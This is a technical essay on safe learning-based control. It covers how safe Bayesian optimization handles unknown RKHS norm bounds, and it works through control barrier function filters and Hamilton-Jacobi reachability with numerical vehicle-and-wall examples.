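### Why nobody can supply the norm

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024) say in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that control engineers currently cannot bound the norm reliably from what they know about their systems. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm. For common kernels, for example, it is a kind of energy that counts fast oscillations heavily. But an engineer who knows the weight of a robot arm and the power of its motors has no method to turn those facts into a value of B. Most other uses of kernels avoid the problem because they only require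 the norm to be finite.

Measurements can show that the assumed norm bound B is too low, but generally not that it is high enough. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that finite data generally give only a lower bound on the norm, equal to the norm of the simplest function that passes through the readings. With the squared-exponential kernel, a single reading of 1 shows that the norm is at least 1. A second reading of −1, one length scale away, would raise this lower bound to 2.25. But if the safety threshold is 0, that second reading is already a failure. The measurements most likely to reveal that B is too low are therefore often unsafe ones that B was supposed to prevent.

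Newer theory still relies on the assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the guarantee to many kinds of noise but still assumes a bound on the norm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a known bound on the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and a prior model. An accurate simulator would make this bound smaller, but someone must still bound the simulator's error. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (November 2026) also assumes that the norm is at most B.

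### A slope limit in place of the norm

The repair in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* is an algorithm named LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which takes B out of the safety check. It goes back to the plain slope limit L and adds a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at x, it certifies every x′ that satisfies

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The Gaussian process still determines which certified input to try next, but not which inputs LoSBO certifies. Users can therefore change the kernel or the multiplier during a run without affecting the safety guarantee. The guarantee is also deterministic, so every trial is safe if L and E are correct and the seed is safe.

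LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable input. Its designers suspect that it fails to explore some functions properly, though they met none in their experiments. Its safety check also doesn't combine several readings, as a Gaussian process can. LoSBO still scored 90.9% in the table, compared with 82.5% for SafeOpt with the exact norm, because SafeOpt's valid bands are so wide.

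This comparison favors LoSBO because the researchers calculated the steepest slope of each test function and set L just 10% above it, which no real user could do. A user would have to derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, as Fiedler and colleagues suggest. Estimating L from trials is circular, because those trials would already have to be safe.

The slope can be extremely steep where the unsafe region begins. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at each step. If the distance starts at 1, then after 100,000 steps it is about 0.00005 for a = 0.9999 and about 22,000 for a = 1.0001. A slope limit that covers this jump would be so large that LoSBO could hardly explore.

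LoSBO therefore still depends on a number that data cannot confirm. But this number is a maximum rate of change, which is an improvement because engineers can interpret it and argue about whether a proposed value is plausible.

### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach keeps SafeOpt's confidence bands but estimates B during the run. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, have the learner generate thousands of random functions that agree with the readings, allowing for noise. The readings determine some of the weights on the kernel bumps, and the learner draws the others at random from a range that the user chooses. The learner then requires

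B ≥ average norm + (largest norm − smallest norm) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2q)),

where q is the number of random functions, and the largest and smallest norms are the extremes that the chosen range allows. If the norms can lie between 0 and 10, then with q = 5,000 and δ = 0.1 the margin above the average is only 0.17. In a toy example with a true norm of 1, the required B fell from 5.71 with 5 readings to 1.71 with 50.

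The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. It covers only the error from generating a finite number of functions. Applying the result to the real system requires a separate assumption, that the random functions' average norm is at least as high as the true function's. Generating more functions shrinks the margin but doesn't make this assumption more likely to hold. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that it can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, the readings are few and the range of weights is too narrow.

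The PACSBO paper tests both algorithms when they start by underestimating the norm of a function whose true norm is 2. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 ran an unsafe trial, while PACSBO with a narrow range of weights stayed safe. However, PACSBO also uses a neural network to make a first guess at the norm. The paper warns that with such a narrow range the final estimate may come from the network alone, in which case the theorem offers little protection.

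#### Ranking instead of averaging

The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues ranks the norms instead of averaging them. Suppose the learner generates 1,000 random functions, and the norm of the true function is one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the 1,001 norms is then equally likely to be the largest, so the true norm exceeds all the others with probability 1/1,001. Setting B to the largest random norm would be very cautious, so the method discards some of the largest and uses the highest that remains. With the settings in their experiments, it can discard nearly 80 and still guarantee, with 99% confidence, that B is high enough with probability at least 90%. This guarantee follows from a theorem in the scenario approach, a technique for making decisions from random samples.

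Multiplying this 90% by the 99% chance that the bands hold when B is correct gives a guarantee of about 89% for the whole run, so the theorem allows roughly one unsafe run in nine. The proof also has the learner keep the lowest B it has found so far, so later readings can lower the bound but never raise it, even if they make the function look rougher than expected.

The argument applies to a real system only if its safety function resembles a draw from the learner's generator. In the experiments, the generator summed about 500 kernel bumps with weights between −1 and 1. If a robot's safety function is rougher than almost any function this generator produces, B will be too low on nearly every run, despite the theorem's 90% guarantee. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the true function is fixed, that nobody can sample from nature's distribution, and that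 their assumption therefore imposes a prior.

The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions, or 1%, when up to 10% was permitted. But these functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of functions. The evidence from control tasks is more varied. In six simulated tasks with one to eight adjustable parameters, the method stayed safe and improved performance, whereas SafeOpt with too small a norm often failed, for instance by crashing a lunar lander. The method also tuned a physical Furuta pendulum for 30 trials without a failure. Part of its advantage came from estimating separate norms for small regions around the tested inputs, which kept roughness in distant, unsafe regions from making it overcautious.

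#### Newer estimators

Wenzel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no earlier estimator of a function's norm was both reliable and well founded in theory. Their method measures the function on finer and finer grids and computes the norm of the simplest function through each set of readings. These norms rise toward the true norm. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks at a predictable rate, so the method can extrapolate to the true norm. For example, if the squared norm is 3, then 3.5, then 3.75 as the grid spacing halves, each increase is half the previous one. Continuing that pattern gives a squared norm of 4, so the estimated norm is 2.

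The method requires noise-free measurements, and the learner must be able to measure safely wherever the grid requires. This suits a function that a computer can evaluate, such as the output of a slow controller that engineers want to imitate with a faster one. A safe learner on a physical robot lacks this access because its task is to find out where it can safely measure. The theory also doesn't cover the squared-exponential kernel.

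*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, from April 2026, does not use the norm. The user specifies how to generate random functions, which may include sudden jumps. The learner adjusts each function to fit the readings and uses their lowest and highest values at each input as bounds. With one unknown function on a grid of 100 inputs, the basic theorem requires about 2,300 random functions for bounds that hold with probability 90% at 99% confidence. The algorithm tuned a Furuta pendulum for 20 trials without a violation.

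The theorem again assumes that the true function is one more draw, this time from the adjusted functions. Even a correct recipe wouldn't ensure this, because the adjustment generally does not produce the posterior distribution. The paper states that its distribution over functions is a modeling choice. A user may find it easier to judge whether sample functions look realistic than to judge a value of B, but realistic-looking samples don't prove that the recipe includes the dangerous cases.

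### Capping the rate of unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, avoid all assumptions about the constraint function by allowing some unsafe trials. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the share of these trials at or below a chosen rate α. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows uncertainty intervals according to how often they have been wrong.

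The algorithm maintains a running score, which it updates after each trial:

new score = old score + η · (e − a)

Here e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size, and a is a target rate slightly below α. The confidence multiplier increases with the score. It is 0 when the score is 0 or less, so the learner treats the Gaussian process's mean prediction as exact. It is infinite when the score is 1 or more, so the learner can only use its safe seed.

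For a run of 100 trials with α = 0.1 and η = 2, the paper's formula gives a ≈ 0.086. If the score starts at 0 and the first trial is unsafe, it jumps to 1.83. Each safe trial lowers it by 0.17, so the learner has to return to the seed five times before it can explore again. Since no trial can be unsafe while the score is at least 1, the score cannot rise far above 1. The run therefore has at most 10 unsafe trials, even if the constraint function is jagged and the kernel fits it badly.

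If the safety readings are noisy, the learner also needs a known limit on how often large errors occur. It then counts a trial as unsafe unless the reading clears the threshold by a margin. For 25 trials with Gaussian noise and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations. The rate of unsafe trials is then guaranteed to stay within α only with probability at least 1 − δ.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on a synthetic problem with noise-free safety readings. With the right kernel and a large enough B, SafeOpt had no unsafe trials. When they made the length scale three times too long, more than 30% of its trials were unsafe for much of the 50-trial run. SAFE-BOCP, with α set at 0.3, stayed below that rate throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20, while SafeOpt leveled off at 94.5%.

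SAFE-BOCP removes the smoothness assumption, although it still needs a safe seed. But it becomes cautious only after a failure, which the learner has to survive. That is reasonable for recommending movies, another test case in the paper, where an unsafe trial is a film the user rates below 4 out of 5. A limit of 10 crashes in 100 flights is useless for a drone that breaks on its first crash.

### Priors from related tasks

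A learner can also get its prior from earlier tasks, for instance by fitting a kernel to data from other robots of the same model. Rothfuss and colleagues applied this idea, known as meta-learning, to safe Bayesian optimization. Zhang and colleagues note that the approach relies on data from similar problems and has no formal safety guarantee.

If data from related robots justify a lower B, the learner can certify more from each measurement and explore the same region in fewer trials.

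Tokmak and colleagues' ranking argument also works with real robots in place of random functions, as long as the tasks are similar enough that the robots differ only by chance. Suppose a company has data from 19 such robots and adds a new one. Each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest norm, so if the learner sets B to the highest of the 19 earlier norms, B is too low with probability 1/20. Reducing that probability to 1/1,000 would take 999 earlier robots. The company would also need to know the earlier norms exactly, but its data provide only lower bounds. If the new robot carries a heavier load than any of the others, the difference is no longer due only to chance, and the 1/20 figure doesn't apply.

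## Control barrier functions

A safety filter based on a control barrier function checks actions during a trial, often hundreds of times per second, whereas safe Bayesian optimization usually evaluates a controller setting by the score of a whole trial. The filter uses a model of how the system moves to predict whether a proposed action would bring the system too close to danger, and if so, it corrects the action before the system executes it. Because safety depends on the filter, any controller can propose the actions, including a partly trained reinforcement learner.

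### The barrier condition

Most of the theory concerns control-affine systems, whose state x changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here u is the control input, such as a motor force. The drift f(x) is how the state would change if u were zero, and g(x) describes how u affects the state. The system can be highly nonlinear in x, but doubling u always doubles its effect.

The designer describes the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The goal is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 from then on. As the state moves, h changes at the rate

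ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved that a set with a smooth boundary is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. A controller that reacts only at the boundary has to change its input abruptly there, so later methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set. That is safe, but the system can then never move any closer to danger. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this history up to the condition now in general use:

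ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The value of h may decrease quickly far from the boundary but only slowly near it, and must not decrease at the boundary itself. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, at least one permitted input satisfies this condition.

The simplest choice is α(h) = λh, where λ is a positive constant. In that case, the proof of invariance takes one line:

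d/dt (e^(λt) h) = e^(λt) (ḣ + λh) ≥ 0

Since e^(λt) h never decreases, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−λt). The margin can shrink by at most a fixed proportion each second, so it never reaches zero. If a gust of wind pushes the system out of the set, h becomes negative and the condition forces it to rise, which moves the system back toward the set.

Ames and colleagues also prove a converse. If a controller can keep a closed and bounded safe set forward invariant, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α. With a suitable α, the condition is therefore no stricter than necessary.

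### Changing an action as little as possible

Suppose a controller proposes the input k. Write a for ∇h·g, the effect of each unit of input on ḣ, and b for ∇h·f + α(h). The barrier condition is then a·u + b ≥ 0, which is linear in u, and the filter solves a quadratic program:

minimize ‖u − k‖² subject to a·u + b ≥ 0

If k meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted input lies on the edge where a·u + b = 0, and the shortest way to the edge runs at right angles to it, along a. Substituting u = k + μa into the edge equation gives μ = −(a·k + b)/‖a‖², so the filter applies

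u = k − (a·k + b) a/‖a‖².

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) derive this formula for k = 0 in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. They also prove that the resulting input varies smoothly enough for the invariance theorem to apply, as long as a is never zero.

The program can also include a performance goal. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) use the example of cruise control, where a car should hold its set speed and keep its distance from the car in front. The program may violate the speed goal at a penalty but must always meet the distance condition, so the car slows down when the two conflict. They report that controllers of this type have run on a walking robot and on scale-model cars at 200 to 1,000 updates per second.

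### A vehicle and a wall

If a vehicle is at distance d from a wall and the controller directly commands its speed v toward the wall, then ḋ = −v. With h = d and λ = 1 per second, the barrier condition is −v ≥ −d, so v may be at most d per second.

When the vehicle is 5 m from the wall, the controller requests 8 m/s. In the formula, a = −1, b = 5 and k = 8, so a·k + b = −3 and the filter lowers the speed by 3 m/s, to 5 m/s. If the controller keeps requesting 8 m/s, the distance follows 5e^(−t), so the vehicle is 1.8 m from the wall after one second and 0.25 m after three, and never reaches it. A request for 3 m/s would pass unchanged until the vehicle was 3 m away. Under the older condition, ḣ ≥ 0, the vehicle could not have approached the wall at all.

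A larger λ makes the intervention later and more abrupt. With λ = 2, the vehicle may drive at 8 m/s until it is 4 m away, but it then has to brake at 16 m/s², which is more than ordinary tires can provide.

The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras describe the usual implementation in *Learning for Feasible and Safe Control with Control Barrier Functions*. It solves a new optimization problem at each time step and applies the solution until the next step. A vehicle that starts 5 m from the wall and holds 5 m/s for a tenth of a second still has 4.5 m left, but it would hit the wall if it held that speed for more than a second.

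### When the model is wrong

Now suppose that a slope adds 0.5 m/s toward the wall and the model omits it. The filter still permits v = d, so the true distance changes at the rate ḋ = −d − 0.5. From 5 m, it follows

d(t) = 5.5e^(−t) − 0.5,

which reaches zero after 2.4 seconds. At that moment the filter commands a speed of zero, but the vehicle keeps drifting. Past the boundary, the condition v ≤ d requires a negative speed, so the filter commands the vehicle to reverse. The reverse speed cancels the drift only at d = −0.5. The vehicle can therefore end up to 0.5 m past the boundary, but no further. That may be harmless if the boundary is a line painted a meter short of the wall. If it is the wall itself, the vehicle crashes.

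Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, prove a general version of this result. If a disturbance lowers ḣ by at most w and α(h) = λh, the system stays in the larger set where h ≥ −w/λ. Doubling λ in the example would halve the overshoot to 0.25 m, but the vehicle would have to brake more sharply. A designer who knows that the drift is at most 0.5 m/s can also tighten the condition to v ≤ d − 0.5, which keeps the vehicle from crossing the boundary. If the drift is actually 0.8 m/s, the vehicle can still end up 0.3 m past it.

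Model error matters most at the boundary. Xu and colleagues show that the original set remains invariant if the error is zero there, even if it is large deep inside.

In other systems, a small disturbance can push the state arbitrarily far outside the safe set. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u, with x ≤ 2 as the safe set. Without disturbances, an input of zero keeps the system safe. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the input when x = 2, then ẋ = −2 + 4 = 2, and x grows without bound. They add an input that pushes the state away from danger in proportion to how strongly the input affects h. In the example, this added input is −x², and it guarantees that x never exceeds 2.25. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same kind of guarantee for humanoid robots.

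If the vehicle's sensor overestimates distance by 0.5 m, the vehicle ends up as far past the boundary as it did with the drift. Kolathaya and Ames recall earlier experiments in which small sensing errors took vehicles over the edges of narrow lanes, and delays in sensing and actuation made flying robots collide. Engineers usually added a buffer but had no theory for choosing its size.

### Constraints on position and limits on braking

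A real vehicle cannot change its speed instantly. Its controller commands an acceleration u, so ḋ = −v and v̇ = u. With h = d, the rate of change is ḣ = −v, which does not contain u, so the filter cannot immediately change ḣ by choosing a different u. The input appears only in the second derivative of h. Such a constraint has relative degree two, as limits on a robot's position typically do.

A high-order barrier function solves this by turning the earlier speed limit into a barrier of its own. Define

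ψ = ḣ + λ₁h = λ₁d − v.

As long as ψ stays non-negative, h satisfies the original barrier condition and the vehicle stays safe. The derivative of ψ does contain u, so the filter can enforce ψ̇ ≥ −λ₂ψ, which works out as

u ≤ −λ₁v + λ₂(λ₁d − v).

With both constants at 1, this is u ≤ d − 2v. A vehicle 5 m from the wall at 5 m/s must brake at 5 m/s² or more. The guarantee applies only if the vehicle starts with v ≤ d, so it does not cover one that starts 5 m from the wall at 8 m/s. Xiao and colleagues give the general form, which repeats the step until the input appears. Ames and colleagues used a related construction in simulations of a two-legged robot crossing stepping stones. Two barriers guided the swinging foot onto the next stone by keeping it inside one circle and outside another.

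Limits on the input create a harder problem, because the quadratic program may have no solution. Suppose the vehicle can brake at no more than 8 m/s². From 8 m/s it can stop within 4 m, so at a distance of 5 m it can still avoid the wall. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 2, it also starts inside the region that the barrier is supposed to keep it in, because 8 is less than 2 × 5. But the condition requires braking at 12 m/s², which exceeds the limit. Raising λ₂ to 4 lowers the required braking to exactly 8 m/s², but after a tenth of a second of full braking it rises to 9.3 m/s². The program is solved only for the current instant, so a solution at one step does not guarantee one at the next.

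In 2016, Ames and colleagues described the design of high-order barriers under input limits as an open question. The 2019 overview gives one answer, which starts from an evasive maneuver that the designer already has, such as full braking. For each state, h is the smallest margin that the system would reach if it began the maneuver now. For a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s², this is

h = d − v²/16,

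which equals 5 − 4 = 1 at 5 m and 8 m/s. Full braking keeps h constant until the vehicle stops, so the program always has a solution while h ≥ 0. If the brakes can only manage 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 6.4 m and h is −1.4, so the vehicle is already in the unsafe set.

So the designer has to know where the wall is, how the vehicle moves, and how well the brakes work. A braking value measured on a dry road makes the method certify some unsafe states as safe on a wet one. The method can also be too cautious, because it certifies only states from which the chosen maneuver succeeds. If that maneuver is braking, it leaves out states from which only swerving might avoid the wall. Reachability analysis aims to find the largest possible safe set. For many systems h also has no simple formula, and computing it and its gradient by simulation takes much longer as the number of state variables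 grows.

Xiao and colleagues use learning to avoid dead ends. For simple obstacles, such as circles, they tune the constants in the barrier so that the program stays solvable. Obstacles with sharp corners are harder for a robot that can't move sideways, because whether it gets stuck depends on where it starts. For these, they sample states near the obstacle, simulate the filter for several steps from each state and record whether the program stops having a solution. They then train a classifier to separate the two groups and add its boundary as another barrier. The robot can still reach a dead end where the classifier is wrong, so they repeatedly retrain it on the states it misclassifies.

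### Learning how the system moves

If the designer has a valid barrier but only a rough model, the learner can estimate the missing part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017) does this for a simulated quadrotor and enlarges the certified region as the model improves. *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani, 2020) learns the model first and then searches for a barrier that allows for the model's uncertainty, with a jet engine as the example.

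The filter then has to satisfy the barrier condition in the worst plausible case:

μ(x, u) − βσ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here μ and σ describe the prediction of ḣ, and β is again the confidence multiplier. The uncertainty depends on the input, so the quadratic program becomes a second-order cone program, which is slightly more complicated, but computers can still solve it in real time.

*Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi et al., 2022) examines when this program has a solution. Consider a car that has only accelerated so far. Its model has little data about the brakes, so the model's uncertainty grows with every unit of braking. Suppose the model estimates that each unit of braking raises ḣ by 1, with a confidence margin of 1.5. In the worst case, each extra unit lowers ḣ by 0.5, so the filter cannot certify safety by braking harder. With a margin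 of 0.4, each unit raises ḣ by at least 0.6, so hard enough braking always satisfies the condition.

Their algorithm therefore tests the brakes early. Whenever the uncertainty about the safest direction of control nearly outweighs that direction's estimated effect, the car applies an input in that direction and records the response, even if the car in front is still far away. In their simulation, a car with a target speed of 24 m/s approached another moving at 14 m/s and had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. The algorithm started without data and, as the car drove, extended the region where it had a reliable way to brake.

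Castañeda and colleagues prove that the set is invariant with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that h is a valid barrier for the true system, that the car starts with a usable safe direction, and that the RKHS norm of the model error has a known bound. Safe Bayesian optimization also assumes such a bound, and its users have no practical way to check it. The theorem also uses the very conservative multiplier from the original SafeOpt proof and places no limit on the input, so it assumes that the car can always brake hard enough.

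*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner et al., 2025) allows the program to have no solution temporarily. The filter keeps a small safety margin, so the system is still some distance from the boundary when this happens. The algorithm then applies the input with the highest upper confidence bound on ḣ, measures the result and updates the model, repeating this until a solution exists again. It does not certify each exploratory input individually. The proof relies on a limit on how fast the state can change, which gives a minimum time for the system to use up the margin. If that time is 0.1 seconds and the model needs at most 1,000 measurements, the system has to take 10,000 measurements per second.

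They tested the method in two simulations, using 10 data points to set the kernel and taking a measurement every 10 microseconds. In a cruise-control task with no prior model, the optimization problem often had no solution at first, but after about 6 seconds the algorithm no longer needed to explore. With a quadrotor, this took about 2 seconds. The barrier values stayed positive in both runs shown. They also ran 100 simulations from different starting states at various measurement rates. At low rates the method sometimes failed, though less often than one that explored with random inputs. The required measurement rate is therefore a serious obstacle on real hardware.

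In the physical experiments of *Neural Barriers* (2026), a controller that adapted a less accurate model violated its safety constraint when the dynamics changed drastically. A neural network that learned the model error during the run reduced the violations considerably. Without earlier training, the network's predictions began to match the measurements closely after about 35 seconds of a 150-second run.

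### Learning the barrier itself

Even with a perfect model, a designer still has to write down h. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) explain in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that this often takes a lot of expertise, and that designers usually don't know in advance how large the safe set can be.

One shortcut is to label states as safe or unsafe, train a classifier on them and use its output as h. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) points out that this does not ensure that an action satisfying the barrier condition exists. For the braking vehicle, a classifier trained on whether the vehicle is touching the wall could learn h = d. This function ignores speed, so it would classify a vehicle one meter from the wall at 30 m/s as safe.

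Robey and colleagues instead learn from safe demonstrations, such as a human driving a car, and assume that the dynamics are known. They require three things of the learned function:

- At each demonstrated state, h is at least a positive margin.
- At each demonstrated state, the expert's action satisfies the barrier condition.
- At sampled points in a thin layer around the region that the demonstrations cover, h is at most −γ, where γ is another positive margin.

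The points in the layer need not be dangerous. The method treats unfamiliar territory as unsafe, so nobody has to demonstrate a crash.

Meeting these requirements at the sampled points is not enough, because the system also passes through the states between them. Robey and colleagues close the gap with a slope limit. Suppose h has slope limit L and every point in the layer lies within ε of a sample. Then h is at most −γ + Lε throughout the layer, which is negative if

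ε < γ/L.

With γ = 0.1 and L = 2, every point in the layer must be less than 0.05 from a sample. The barrier condition must also be extended from the samples to the points between them. If ḣ + α(h) under the expert's action exceeds zero by some margin at every demonstrated state, and its slope is limited, then the condition also holds between demonstrations that are close enough together.

The slope limit here applies to a known function, the learned h, rather than an unknown one as in safe Bayesian optimization, so a computer can bound the slope. The slope of ḣ also depends on the dynamics, and the proof relies on the model for that part.

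The requirements can contradict each other. Suppose both margins are 0.1 and the sample spacing is 0.05 on each side of the edge. The function may then have to fall by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, which requires a slope of 2. But at that spacing the slope must be less than 0.1/0.05 = 2. If the safe margin is only 0.02, a slope of 1.2 is enough and both requirements can hold.

Robey and colleagues checked all their conditions explicitly in a two-dimensional problem, but doing so for large neural networks is much harder. They also learned barriers that kept two simulated drones apart, in one case learning from people who steered the drones in a video game. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) added error bounds for the model and the sensors, and tested the approach with camera images in a driving simulator.

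A Gaussian process can also represent the barrier itself. *Gaussian Control Barrier Functions* (2022) reports tests on a small quadrotor that built its barrier while exploring around obstacles. The method stored up to 300 samples and solved each quadratic program in under 5 milliseconds.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tests a barrier trained to separate safe from unsafe states on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. The researchers deliberately trained the car's controller on both safe and unsafe demonstrations, and without a filter only 41% of its runs were free of collisions. The barrier kept the car safe at a similarly high rate to a filter that intervenes only at the last moment, but its corrections were 45% smaller on average. This depended on a training penalty that kept the learned function smooth. Without the penalty, the corrections were only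 13% smaller, because a function that jumps from safe to unsafe leaves the filter little time to act, even if it classifies states correctly.

*ORN-CBF* (2025) ran a neural barrier, trained on synthetic data, on a ground robot at 200 updates per second. Among randomly placed obstacles, it did significantly better than planners that predicted the robot's path 20 times per second, though with only 10 runs per method. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that the value of such a barrier briefly became negative during a hardware run, meaning the robot had left the set the filter was supposed to keep it in. A physical safety margin around the obstacles prevented a collision, and the filter brought the value back above zero.

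## Reachability analysis

The braking barrier h = d − v²/16 in the last section covered only one maneuver. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis searches over every possible maneuver and computes the whole unsafe set from a description of failure and a model of the system.

The designer supplies four things:

- **The failure set**, in the form of a margin function l(x) that is negative inside the set and at least zero outside it. The usual choice is the distance to the failure set.
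- **A model of motion**, ẋ = f(x, u, d), where u is the control input and d is a disturbance such as wind.
- **Limits on the control input**, such as the strongest possible braking.
- **Limits on the disturbance**, such as the strongest gust.

*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) gives the example of two aircraft whose failure set contains every state in which they are within five miles of each other. The unsafe set extends many miles in front of an aircraft but not far behind it, because aircraft always move forward. This shape follows from the four inputs, so nobody has to draw it by hand.

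### The safety value function

Leave disturbances aside for the moment. From a state x, each plan for the control input produces a path, and each path has a smallest margin. The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin under the best plan:

V(x) = max over plans of [ min over t ≥ 0 of l(x(t)) ]

If V(x) is at least zero, some plan avoids failure forever. If it is negative, every plan fails, so x is in the unsafe set. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 therefore form the largest safe set that the model allows. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so high rewards at other times can offset a crash. Taking the minimum over time prevents this.

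In discrete time, V satisfies a recursion:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u V(x′) }

Here x′ is the state that follows x under the input u. The value of a state is the lower of its own margin and the best value among the possible next states.

Take a car whose speed and distance from a wall are whole numbers. In each step, the driver either holds the speed or lowers it by 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The margin l is the distance, so a negative value means that the car has hit the wall. A computer starts with V = l, which gives the car at distance 2 and speed 3 a value of 2. The first round of the recursion looks one step ahead. Braking would put the car at distance 0 with speed 2, so its value drops to 0. In the same round, the value of that next state drops to −1, because the car moves at least one more unit even if the driver brakes again. The second round passes the −1 back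 to the car at distance 2, where it stays. The computer has now found, without a real crash, that this car will hit the wall within two steps whatever the driver does. At distance 3 and the same speed, the car can just stop in time, and its value settles at 0.

Real systems also move between time steps. A car at 20 m/s covers 2 meters in a tenth of a second, and the recursion doesn't check what it passes through on the way. The continuous-time equation closes this gap by shrinking the step to zero. For a period that ends at time T, it reads

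min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Both expressions inside the braces must be nonnegative, and at least one must be zero. Because the first is nonnegative, the value cannot exceed the current margin. Where the value is below the current margin, the worst moment is still to come, and the second expression must be zero. The value then stays constant along the best path toward that moment. The input u that attains the maximum is the safest action at x, so solving the equation gives a fallback policy as well as a safe set.

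Mitchell and colleagues proved that the sign of the solution separates the unsafe set from the rest. A simpler equation would use only the margin at time T, so a car that drove into the failure set and out again before T would count as safe. Their formulation prevents this by freezing the system once it enters the failure set. V has kinks wherever the best action switches, for instance from swerving left to swerving right. It has no ordinary derivative at these points, so the proof uses a generalized type of solution called a viscosity solution.

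For most systems V has no formula, so a computer approximates it on a grid of states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, put the practical limit at about six state variables on standard hardware. The approximation approaches the true V as the grid becomes finer, but a finite grid leaves some error. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2005 that the schemes available for their equation could not rule out errors that make unsafe states appear safe.

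### The disturbance as an opponent

To include disturbances, the method treats the problem as a game between two players. The controller picks u to make the smallest margin as large as possible, and an opponent picks d to make it as small as possible:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x′) }

The opponent moves second, knowing the controller's current input but not its future ones. Mitchell and colleagues gave the opponent this advantage because it can only make the computed unsafe set larger.

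Reachability analysis treats disturbances such as wind as an opponent, even though wind does not react to the pilot. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that, whatever the controller does, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for it. A controller that stays safe against an opponent who always finds this disturbance will also stay safe against every other disturbance within the limits. The guarantee therefore needs no probabilities, and it covers unlikely sequences of gusts as well as typical ones, provided that no gust exceeds the limit.

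This protection can make the method too cautious. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the game lets an uncertain quantity jump from moment to moment, even if the real quantity is constant. Suppose a car's steering pulls to one side by a fixed but unknown amount. The game lets the steering pull left at one moment and right at the next, always at the worst time. The computed safe set may then be much smaller than the true one.

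### A car, a wall and its brakes

A car drives toward a wall at 20 m/s, with no room to swerve, and its brakes deliver 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters, so it must begin braking at least 25 meters from the wall. Since full braking is the best the driver can do, the value function is

V(d, v) = d − v²/16,

the same function as the braking barrier. It also satisfies the continuous-time equation. Under full braking, the distance and the stopping distance both shrink by v meters per second, so V stays constant.

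If the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. At any distance between 25 and 40 meters it is certain to hit the wall, but V, computed with the wrong brake limit, is positive there and so wrongly marks those distances as safe. A car that relies on V and starts braking at 25 meters hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

The solver computed V correctly for the assumed brake limit, but that limit is the structural prior, and V is correct only for a car that meets it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes V as classifying states for specified dynamics, actuation limits and disturbance assumptions. The same error in the brake limit makes V wrongly classify less than 4 meters of road as safe at 10 m/s, but about 34 meters at 30 m/s.

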